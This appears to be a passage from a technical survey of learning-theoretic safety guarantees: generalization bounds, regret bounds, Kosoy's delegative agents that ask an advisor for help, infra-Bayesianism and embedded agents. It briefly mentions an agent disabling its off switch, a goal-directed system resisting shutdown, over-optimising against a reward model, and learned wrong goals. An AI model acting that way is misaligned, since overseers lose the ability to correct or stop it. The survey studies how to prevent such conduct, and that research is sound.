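Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, try to avoid compression. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and add to the training error a penalty that depends on how evenly the images are spread over the regions. They report non-vacuous bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters. In the best case, a large vision transformer has a bound of 30% and an actual error of 20%.

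These numbers are hard to accept as guarantees. With randomly placed regions, the penalty for ResNet50 is 36.65 percentage points, the same as for the much larger ResNet101, because training error is the only property of the network in the formula. Networks can memorize random labels, as Zhou and colleagues note. One that memorized random labels for all the ImageNet training images would have a training error of zero and would get 99.9% of new images wrong, but the formula would still put its error below 37%. Than and Phan state the theorem for any model that may depend on the training data, so it can't be correct as stated.

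Bazinet and colleagues take a safer approach, bounding the original network's error using a second, simpler network, the surrogate, that does have a good bound. If the surrogate's error is at most 20% and the two networks disagree on at most 15% of inputs, the original network's error is at most 35%. Measuring disagreement requires only unlabelled images that neither network trained on. The table gives their bounds for a small MNIST network and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Guessing has 90% error on both datasets.

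| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Than and Phan's method, on data not used for training | 86.6% | 90.6% |

The good results are partly due to testing on held-out data. The surrogate in the first of these rows trains on a subset of the data and is tested on the rest. The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate first trains normally on half of the data, and the compressed part that follows, about 30 bytes, barely improves it. The bound therefore mainly shows that a network does well on images it hasn't trained on.

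An ordinary test set measures a finished network's accuracy better than a compression bound does. With 10,000 fresh examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error. Compression bounds are interesting mostly because they connect good performance on new data with the simplicity of the solution.

### Policies and reward models

Reinforcement learning violates the assumption that examples are independent. The 2026 survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* lists the obstacles: steps within an episode are correlated, the policy influences which states are visited, and estimates of its return can vary a lot.

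If many independent levels of a deterministic game are available, one way around this is to count each level as a single example. A simulator can replay every saved level with any policy, so the compression bound applies with n as the number of levels. A policy network of 200,000 parameters, about the size of the one that steered the mouse towards cheese, takes up 800,000 bits at 4 bits per parameter. Reducing the bound's penalty to 5 percentage points for a network of this size would take about 111 million levels.

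*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) gives a bound for data from one long run. The bound depends on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the current state no longer depends on the starting state. A million steps with a mixing time of 1,000 are worth roughly a thousand independent observations. The paper's algorithm recomputes the bound periodically during training and uses it to guide learning. This approach suits environments where the agent keeps returning to the same states. If an environment contains a trap that the agent rarely falls into, the mixing time is very long, and data recorded before the fall contain no information about what happens afterward.

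Training a reward model is closer to ordinary prediction, since the model learns to predict which of two answers people preferred. If the comparisons are independent, the usual bound applies, but there are far fewer comparisons than tokens. With 100,000 comparisons, a model of 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each would have a penalty of about 220, and any penalty above 1 makes the bound useless. The penalty is much smaller if only the changes to a base model fixed beforehand have to be described. In a review-classification experiment, Bazinet and colleagues compressed such changes to about 2 KB, which would give a penalty of about 0.24 here. Even then, the guarantee would cover only pairs like those that people compared. Further training against the reward model pushes a language model towards answers with unusually high scores, which may be quite different from the answers in those pairs.

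Compression can also limit overfitting by AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent that tries hundreds of ideas on the same validation data will find some that work by luck. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), the agent must summarize its method in a message of limited length, from which a second system rebuilds the model. The generalization bound's penalty depends on the number of possible messages, not the number of attempts. With 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 100,000 validation examples, it is about 7 percentage points. The bound covers only the rebuilt model, but if that model matches the original's validation score, this is good evidence that the original method was simple too.

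### What a guarantee on average error leaves open

All these bounds concern an average over the training distribution, and an agent's own actions can take it out of that distribution. This already happens on a small scale in text generation. The token-level bound covers next-token predictions after contexts from the training data, but once a language model has written a few sentences, its context includes its own output.

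The average can also be low even if the agent fails in rare situations. If its actions make those situations common, its error rate in use could be close to 100% without contradicting the bound.

Even when the distribution doesn't change, a bound on regret doesn't guarantee that a policy has the intended goal. If the cheese is always in the corner, the bound holds equally for a mouse that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner. The corner-seeking policy plausibly compresses better, since it has a lower local learning coefficient, and if so its bound is tighter.

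Defenders of the bounds can reasonably reply that they were meant to answer the more basic question of why networks with so many parameters generalize at all. A network that reproduces random labels from ten classes for 40,000 images must contain about 133,000 bits of information, so it can't be compressed below that. Zhou and colleagues found a corresponding pattern when they removed weights from a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Removing half of the weights hardly affected training accuracy, even with completely random labels. Beyond that, accuracy fell faster the more labels were random. Networks trained on real labels can be compressed further, and the compression bound turns this difference into a limit on test error that a parameter count can't provide.

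This explanation is incomplete because compression bounds use the measured length of a network's description without explaining why it is short. Lotfi and colleagues say it isn't clear how larger models become more compressible. A compression bound shows that a network will generalize if training finds a simple solution that fits the data, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds such solutions, which is still an open question about its inductive bias.

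## Regret bounds, irreversible mistakes and asking for help

A regret bound, unlike a bound on average error, covers the situations that an agent's own actions lead it into. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which she first described in 2018, is a research programme built around regret bounds.

### Stating the guarantee first

Kosoy first states as a theorem what a safe agent has to achieve, usually a regret bound that holds in every environment of some class, and then looks for algorithms that meet it. Much AI safety research goes in the opposite order, starting with a type of algorithm, such as a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and then studying how it could become dangerous and how to prevent that. A regret bound guarantees performance, and with a suitable choice of reward it also guarantees safety. For example, if disabling the off switch greatly reduces the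 reward, an agent with a low enough regret bound can't do it often, even if the proof of the bound doesn't mention off switches.

Kosoy's status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), compares such proofs with those in cryptography. A proof reduces the problem to checking its assumptions, which can still fail, just as a secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She doubts that experiments alone can show how results carry over to new scales and architectures. She also wants more than Bayes-optimality, which means doing well on average over many possible worlds. Because the agent acts in only one of them, she asks that it converge to the best behaviour for that world.

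### Two buttons

Traps make that impossible for an agent that learns alone. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 on every press. The other moves the agent to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever it does. The agent doesn't know which button is which and can't find out without pressing one.

Suppose the agent presses the left button first with probability p. Its expected regret over T presses is at least pT if the left button is fatal and at least (1 − p)T if the right one is. These two bounds add up to T, so in at least one of the two worlds the expected regret is at least T/2, or 500 after 1,000 presses and 500,000 after a million. The average regret per press in that world never falls below 1/2. If the prior gives both worlds equal probability, either first press is Bayes-optimal, even though one of them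 is fatal.

Most regret bounds avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that the environment resets after each episode. Others compare the agent with the best policy from its current state, so an agent stuck in a ruined state counts as optimal because nothing it does there matters. The algorithms behind these bounds tend to explore at random, and Kosoy points out that they eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, if one of ten buttons is fatal, an agent that presses a random button on 1% of its steps has a 63% chance of pressing the fatal one within 1,000 steps.

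Even without traps, it is hard to get the regret bound Kosoy would like, which depends only moderately on how complex the environment is. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a counterexample in which the agent must type a password. A 20-bit password adds only 20 bits to the description of the environment, but the agent needs about half a million attempts on average because there are about a million possibilities. The status report also lists the failure of realizability as an open problem, which infra-Bayesianism is meant to address.

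### AIXI and its prior

Kosoy starts from AIXI, which weights each program by its length. That length depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine). For prediction, the choice of language hardly matters, because changing it changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such result holds for AIXI.

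Their dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to an arbitrary computable policy π. It mixes an ordinary universal prior ξ with an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The normalized weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, where ε is any small positive number. While the agent follows π, the two give identical predictions, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent stays with π as long as it expects π to yield more than 1% of the maximum.

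Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which an agent with a finite lifetime considers all actions equally good. They then show that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but an agent that always takes the same action is too.

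These priors are contrived, and the one behind the indifferent agent uses a programming language in which every program is longer than the agent's lifetime. But there is no agreed definition of a "natural" programming language that would exclude them. Predictors avoid the problem because they see the right answer whatever they guess, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Extra exploration can correct a bad prior, but it can also lead the agent into traps.

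### Handing control to an advisor

An agent can learn about a trap without entering it if it can watch someone who avoids it. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent chooses on each step whether to act or let an advisor act in its place, and it sees what the advisor did. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that, in every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε. An advisor can meet both assumptions and still perform badly. In a bandit, where every action is safe, an advisor who chooses at random meets them, so an agent that always delegated could have large regret.

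The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis from its posterior and follows the policy that is optimal for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor could take that action under each of the remaining hypotheses. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. It updates its posterior on everything it sees and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

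In the two-button example, the agent first delegates to the advisor, because under each hypothesis the advisor would never press one particular button. Once the advisor presses the left button, only the hypothesis that the right button is fatal remains, and the agent never needs to ask again.

The bound depends on the discount factor γ, which gives the agent an effective planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Total regret grows like the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations like the horizon to the power 1/4. With constants left out, a horizon of 10,000 steps would mean a regret of 1,000, or 10% of the horizon, and 10 delegations. A horizon of 100 million steps would mean a regret of 1 million, or 1% of the horizon, and 100 delegations.

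However, the bound on worst-case regret per step also has a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the bound is informative only for horizons beyond about 10^18 steps, even before counting the other factors. Even a network with only ten weights, each with two possible values, gives 1,024 hypotheses. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, the true hypothesis must be among the N, and the algorithm has to know the horizon in advance.

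Real people do fall into traps, so in 2021 Kosoy proposed a version in which the advisor only has to judge the risk well. The advisor regularly estimates her chances of success and failure if she carried on alone, and the AI learns to predict both her actions and her later estimates. For example, to act for an hour, the AI could draw five plans from its predictions of her actions and follow the one it expects her to rate highest. If 1% of her own plans lead to a trap, the chosen plan does so at most 5% of the time, even if the AI's ranking favours the bad plans. The AI takes over only if it can show that this makes success more likely than leaving her in control.

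### Mentors and similar situations

Kosoy's method needs a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable for most rich sets of hypotheses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace it with a measure of similarity between situations. At each step their agent sees an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of surviving all T steps. The agent never observes payoffs. It learns only from the mentor's actions, under an assumption called local generalization:

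|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a at input x, m(x) is the mentor's action there, and L is a constant. If the mentor's action was right at x′, taking it at a nearby x loses little payoff.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this isn't enough. If an agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning near-certain catastrophe where the mentor would have been safe. Their proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own safe action, so asking in one section gives the agent no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent has to guess on at least 90% of the steps and is wrong on about half of those. Each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so the agent's chance of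 surviving 450,000 of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that isn't too flexible. One version assumes that the class has a finite VC dimension and that the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. The other version allows any inputs but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. In both, the agent chooses an action by a weighted vote of the policies in the class, and it asks the mentor for help when the current input is far from every earlier input where the mentor took that action.

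In 2024 they left open whether this would work when actions also affect future states and the agent has to earn reward as well as survive. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it does. For one-dimensional states and a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The agent asks at random about T^(3/4), or 32,000, times. This keeps the number of steps on which it disagrees with the mentor to about 32.
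2. It also asks whenever the nearest relevant question was more than T^(−1/2), or 0.001, away. So each disagreement costs at most about 0.001.
3. The total chance of catastrophe from disagreements is therefore about 3%.
4. An agent that rarely does anything the mentor wouldn't do visits nearly the same states as the mentor. Its total regret is at most about T times the figure in step 3, or 32,000 out of a possible million.

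Here regret compares the agent with the mentor when both start from the same state, so if the agent enters a trap the mentor would have avoided, the full loss counts as regret. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can do much better than its advisor.

In n dimensions, both the number of questions and the regret grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants, including the factor for the size of the space.

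| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, first million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

Neural networks often represent their inputs with hundreds of numbers or more, so the guarantee is very weak at that size. Real inputs may vary in far fewer directions, which would help, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of recorded data to improve the bounds, since the agent would no longer have to ask for help across the whole input space.

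### When there is no one to ask

A mentor may be unavailable or have too many systems to supervise. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either run an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0, while running the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The two-button argument does not apply here because the agent knows that doing nothing is safe.

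The analysis assumes that the policy works at the origin, which represents familiar situations, and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two theorems limit what an agent can achieve. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, an agent that always runs the policy on the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is at distance T, where T is the number of rounds, the agent can't tell in advance whether the policy always earns 1 or loses LT − 1 each time. Trying it once could lose nearly LT, and never trying it could mean missing out on a total reward of T.

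Their algorithm runs the policy only within a certain distance of the origin, which limits the size of any loss, and only where past results don't already show that it is harmful. With L = 1 and no noise, if the policy's reward is −0.5 at one input, it must be negative at every input less than 0.5 away. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the regret per round goes to zero. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it too is mainly useful in low dimensions.

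### Does deep reinforcement learning already satisfy a bound?

The algorithms in these theorems are designed to make the proofs work. In an online discussion with Steven Byrnes, a fellow alignment researcher, Kosoy made the bolder claim that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret (average regret over environments drawn from a prior) for some natural prior. She added that deep reinforcement learning already satisfies such bounds, but nobody yet knows how to describe the prior or the rate. As a lead, she cited work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and others showing that training a three-layer network can learn anything a similar network with smooth enough units can express. That work concerns learning from fixed data, where the learner doesn't explore and so can't fall into a trap.

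Kosoy's claim depends on the word "natural", because any computable policy, however bad, has an average regret below ε under a dogmatic prior, which puts almost all its weight on an environment where that policy is optimal. Confirming the claim would therefore take a prior specified without reference to the algorithm's behaviour, a proof of how fast regret falls, and measurements of a real network's regret on environments from that prior. The closest existing result is probably the bandit network of Mikulik and colleagues, whose regret matched the ideal player's under a known prior. But the learner in that result was a trained network with fixed parameters, and Kosoy's claim is about the training algorithm.

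Even if the claim is true, it may not help with irreversible mistakes. In the two-button world, a deep reinforcement-learning agent without an advisor does as badly as any other learner, so its regret can vanish only under a prior that gives little weight to such worlds.

Byrnes's main doubt is about what kind of system could satisfy these theorems. A program that updates probabilities on a list of hypotheses has no goals of its own, but he suspects it could never reach human ability. He thinks inventing new concepts requires a goal-directed search in which the system gets rewards for promising thoughts. Such a system might resist being switched off because that would interrupt its search. If systems of some type can acquire wrong goals that make them perform badly, no regret bound can hold for the whole type, and a valid proof would have to deal with the problem explicitly. He finds it suspicious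 that regret proofs look like ordinary statistics and never discuss such failures.

Kosoy's claim partly answers this, since it would make Bayesian theory relevant to algorithms that don't look Bayesian. But a regret bound can rule out a wrong goal, like the corner-seeking mouse's, only if its prior gives real weight to situations where that goal does harm, and Kosoy's claim doesn't specify the prior.

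Others in the discussion objected that the human still needs convenient qualities, such as well-calibrated estimates of success. Kosoy agreed, and said her method is to start with as many simplifying assumptions as necessary, provided that some of the core difficulty remains, and then remove them. Her proposals follow this pattern. An early version required the human's most likely action to be the best one, the 2019 theorem requires only that the human sometimes acts optimally and that there are no traps, and the 2021 version allows some risk of traps. The assumptions about the AI have changed less. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concedes that the priors for which anyone knows an efficient, nearly Bayes-optimal algorithm exclude traps, usually lack a preference for simplicity, and are too limited for the real world.

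There is little experimental evidence on either side. Kosoy's 2019 paper and the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues contain only theory. Liaw and Plaut ran numerical simulations of their bandit algorithm, which divides the input space into regions and doesn't need a neural network. To use a network with a mentor, engineers would need a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the agent asks for help only when it notices one. Plaut and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent measures distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They describe building such a detector as a major open problem.

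## When the true environment is outside the agent's hypotheses

Most regret bounds, including the one for Kosoy's agent with an advisor, assume realizability. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains why this assumption rarely holds for a real agent. To act nearly optimally under a prior, an agent generally needs a good policy for each hypothesis, and finding one usually requires simulating the hypothesis. The agent's hypotheses must therefore be easy to simulate, but the world around it contains far more computation than it does. Even a world of 300 on-off switches has 2^300 (about 10^90) states, too many for any agent to list.

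The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice in the same way, Alice's simulation has to include Bob's simulation of Alice, which includes another Bob, and so on forever. Unlimited computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. A world with a second AIXI is outside AIXI's hypotheses, because AIXI is not computable. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because each player's beliefs need to give some weight to what the others will actually do.

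### Best in class and best in hindsight

Learning theory handles this case in two standard ways. Agnostic learning requires the learner only to approach the smallest error achievable by any hypothesis in its class. Adversarial regret compares the learner with the best single policy in its class, chosen in hindsight, however the environment changes. Suppose the casino's owner steadily lowers the left lever's rate from 0.8 to 0.2 during the evening while the right lever stays at 0.45. The best constant estimate of the left lever's rate is its average, 0.5, and because that is above 0.45, the left lever is also the best single lever in hindsight. A player who switched levers at the right moment would average about 0.55.

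In the abstract of a 2025 talk for the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, Kosoy says that both approaches have substantial shortcomings. Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain these shortcomings for agents that act in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. When theorists extend regret bounds to a class of hypotheses that excludes the true environment, they add a term that grows linearly with time, at a rate set by the distance between the class and the truth. If that distance adds 0.05 to the regret at each step, the term reaches 5,000 after 100,000 steps. This might be tolerable, but the bounds typically need a hypothesis that is roughly right in every state. Realistic models tend to be good in some regions and badly wrong in others. For example, a robot's map may be accurate only inside the house.

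Adversarial regret works well for a bandit with a few levers, where the best regret guarantee still grows like the square root of the number of rounds. It works much less well when actions have consequences later in an episode. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of environments in which any learner's hindsight regret is exponential in the episode's length. If there are infinitely many actions, the theory also requires the reward to depend on the action in a regular way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day, where a small change in timing can have a large effect on traffic and past timings can change drivers' habits.

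### Sets of probabilities

Kosoy's alternative is to use hypotheses that make weaker claims, so that one of them has a better chance of being true. Imprecise probability represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The usual choice is a credal set κ, which is closed and convex (it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members). Under the maxmin rule, the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward:

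a* = argmax over a of [ min over ν in κ of E_ν[r(a, b)] ]

where b is the unknown state of the world and r is the reward.

The Ellsberg paradox shows how this differs from Bayesian choice. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn as highly as one on black, but value both below a bet on the first urn. No single prior explains this, because the two bets on the second urn would together be worth $100, so if they were valued equally, each would be worth $50, the same as a bet on the first urn. With a credal set in which the probability of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet on the second urn has a worst-case expected payoff of $40. Randomizing then helps, because someone who flips a fair coin to choose between the two bets expects $50 whatever the urn contains. With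 a single prior, a coin flip never improves on the best fixed choice.

Taking the minimum makes the rule look like a game against an opponent. Kosoy stresses that this opponent is only a mathematical way to represent caution about uncertainty that the agent can't quantify.

### A bandit with ranges

Suppose one lever wins with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9 and the other with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The casino's owner may vary the probabilities within those ranges from pull to pull, in response to anything the player has done. A hypothesis that specifies only these ranges stays true throughout, unlike one that gives each lever a constant probability.

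The maxmin rule chooses the second lever, which guarantees 0.5 per pull against 0.4 for the first. A Bayesian who treated every rate in each range as equally likely would choose the first, with a forecast of 0.65 against 0.55. Regret is now measured against the guaranteed value:

regret after N rounds = N × (best worst-case reward per round) − total reward

A player who wins 47 of 100 pulls has a regret of 50 − 47 = 3. A player who wins 58 has a regret of −8, because the owner was more generous than the hypothesis guaranteed. The theorems bound the expected regret when the owner behaves in the worst way the hypothesis allows.

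This is a less demanding standard than regret in hindsight. If the first lever paid 0.9 all evening, a player who always chose the second would have no regret by this standard, but would win 30 to 40 fewer times in 100 pulls than someone who chose the first. Appel and Kosoy point out a partial remedy. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on the whole class must do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the class also includes the true hypothesis that the first lever always pays at least 0.8, the agent must eventually earn about 0.8 per pull.

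The opposite problem is that a hypothesis can be true because it rules out almost nothing. "Each lever wins with some probability between 0 and 1" can't be false, but it guarantees only a reward of zero, so any agent has low regret against it. With imprecise hypotheses, the task is therefore to find constraints that are both true and strong enough to be useful, rather than an exact model of the world.

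### Updating on a set

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism extends these ideas to agents that learn over time. Updating a credal set by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through.

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player wins $1 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, the player is told so and can then bet on red or black for $1. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees an expected $0.67, since the player wins with any ball that isn't red. Planning to bet on red guarantees only $0.33, because there may be no yellow balls. Once the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, updating each hypothesis separately gives red a probability of at least 1/3 and black a probability of at least 0, so the maxmin rule switches to red.

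Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by attaching a constant to each distribution, equal to the reward it expected from the outcomes that have been ruled out. If b is the probability of black, the constant is 2/3 − b, the chance of winning on yellow. Before rescaling, the two bets are worth:

- Black: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, whatever b is.
- Red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which could be as low as 1/3.

The player keeps to the plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the constant is the same for every action and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. In general, though, unlike ordinary Bayesian updating, the update depends on the agent's rewards and on what it would have done in situations that can no longer arise.

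### What the regret theorems guarantee

The strongest regret results so far concern repeated decisions. Kosoy's algorithm for imprecise bandits keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can narrow the set. Its regret over N rounds is at most about

(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N

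leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that hardly grows with N. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of linear constraints that a hypothesis places on the outcomes of an arm. R measures how unevenly the constraints respond to changes in the hypothesis, and S measures the angle at which they meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. If the constraints are nearly tangent to this boundary, S is close to zero and the bound becomes useless. The number of arms doesn't appear, so there can be infinitely many. If there is a clear enough gap between good and bad choices, regret grows only logarithmically with N.

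The theorem has four conditions:

1. Each hypothesis constrains only the average outcome of an arm.
2. The constraints are linear equations, not inequalities.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
4. A finite list of numbers specifies each hypothesis, and the constraints depend linearly on those numbers.

In Kosoy's simplified city, residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total of these trips is constant but unknown, while the split depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights. A hypothesis that specifies the total but not the split meets all four conditions.

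The two-lever example doesn't, because its ranges are inequalities. With only a few arms, the algorithms for adversarial bandits already give a good bound. With many arms, inequalities can make learning much slower. Kosoy constructs a family of problems in which regret must grow like N^((D−3)/(D−1)) as the constraints approach inequalities, where D is the dimension of the space of arms. For D = 21 this is N^0.9, so the loss per round shrinks very slowly. Inequalities make learning hard partly because an average of 0.55 is compatible with a guaranteed rate of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.55.

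Appel and Kosoy's framework is more general and allows any convex set of distributions for each action. It centres on a number that measures how much regret an agent must accept on hypotheses it can't yet tell apart from its current estimate. If this number shrinks like some power of the tolerance for error, and the agent can estimate the environment well enough, regret over N rounds grows like N^p for some p below 1. If the number shrinks more slowly than any power, no algorithm can achieve this rate.

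The estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that makes money when it is true and the market's forecast contradicts it. The forecast is set so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit forever. One extra bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than forecast, because a forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if a hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 agrees with the hypothesis but overestimates the reward.

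The framework also covers episodic reinforcement learning, if one treats choosing a policy for a whole episode as a single action. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T episodes, the regret is about √(H² S³ A T), again ignoring constants and logarithms. For 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, this is 2,000 × √T. Since the benchmark is at most 1 per episode, the bound becomes informative only after about 4 million episodes. Each episode starts afresh, so the result does not cover permanent traps.

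*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction when a hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for each input. For example, the laws of physics limit where a car can be a second from now, but they don't determine what the driver will do. The learner also predicts a set, which is correct if it contains the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes over N rounds is bounded by a constant, grows like √N or equals N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

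Ambiguity can make learning much slower even in the best of these cases. With 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, a good learner makes at most about 10 mistakes. With 1,000 ambiguous ones, it can make up to 999, because the observations don't reveal some mistakes. If the learner predicts "0 or 1" where only 1 is possible, it sees a 1 every time, which fits its prediction. Kosoy's paper weakens realizability but doesn't remove it, because it still assumes that the class contains the true set-valued hypothesis. It leaves the other case open.

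| Setting | Growth of regret or mistakes | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise linear bandits | √N, or log N with a clear gap | Not analysed |
| Robust learning in episodes | √T | Not efficient; whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match the bound is an open question |
| Ambiguous online learning | Constant, √N or N | Manageable for a short list of hypotheses, since the simpler algorithm checks each one every round |

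For the middle row, an efficient algorithm with √T regret exists if the agent can observe its opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural here, since the opponent stands for whatever the agent doesn't know. None of the three papers reports an experiment with a neural network. Other researchers have meta-trained networks to be wary of ambiguity, but that work doesn't test these algorithms or their bounds.

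### Agents that predict themselves

Another response to the grain of truth problem is to enlarge the hypotheses until they include the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces environments with "universes", each of which describes both the agent's behaviour and everything else. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates its beliefs about both. If the true universe has positive weight in the prior, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even when other agents are learning at the same time.

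Self-prediction changes how an agent makes decisions. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In classical game theory, both players should defect, since defecting yields more whatever the other player does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If it believes the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, so the agent does better to cooperate with an exact copy, for which q is 1.

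The agent has reason to expect such similarities because its prior is a version of Solomonoff's, which favours universes with short descriptions. If two agents in a universe run the same million-bit program, the universe's description needs to include that program only once, so it is almost a million bits shorter than if the agents ran two unrelated programs of that length.

The construction gives the true universe positive weight by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It avoids paradoxes by answering at random in borderline cases. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that many reflective oracles exist and that the solution works only if all agents use the same one, which amounts to having a central designer make them compatible. This is a serious limitation for agents built by competing developers,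 but a smaller one for copies of a single model.

The guarantee is also weaker than "universal" may suggest. The agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what happens but can stay wrong about actions the agent never tries. AIXI has the same weakness, and the dogmatic prior relies on it.

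*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers its agents as a theoretical model of systems built on foundation models, large networks trained to predict sequences that can include both actions and observations. Developers now mostly use such a network as the starting point for a policy and then apply reinforcement learning, which reinforces actions that worked in the past. An embedded agent would instead choose its actions using its predictions of the future, including predictions of its own behaviour. The comparison with foundation models is an analogy, and the convergence theorems concern ideal agents that no computer can run exactly. To apply the theorems to a trained network, someone would have to show that the network's implicit prior gives weight to its actual environment, which is another form of the realizability assumption.

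## Selection theorems: what a capable agent must contain

We can measure how well a trained network performs, even though we can't look up its prior or its list of hypotheses. Selection theorems show that any agent that performs well enough on a family of tasks must have a particular structure, such as a world model or a memory that distinguishes certain facts. The proofs don't depend on the agent's architecture or how it learned, so in principle they apply to neural networks as well as ideal Bayesian agents.

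### Wentworth's programme and its first examples

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme for AI alignment that aims to find the "type signature" of an agent: what kind of thing its beliefs and goals are, what information passes between them, and how they correspond to the physical system that implements the agent. Natural selection, market competition and machine-learning training all favour some agents over others. A selection theorem establishes a property of the agents that such a process will favour in a broad class of environments.

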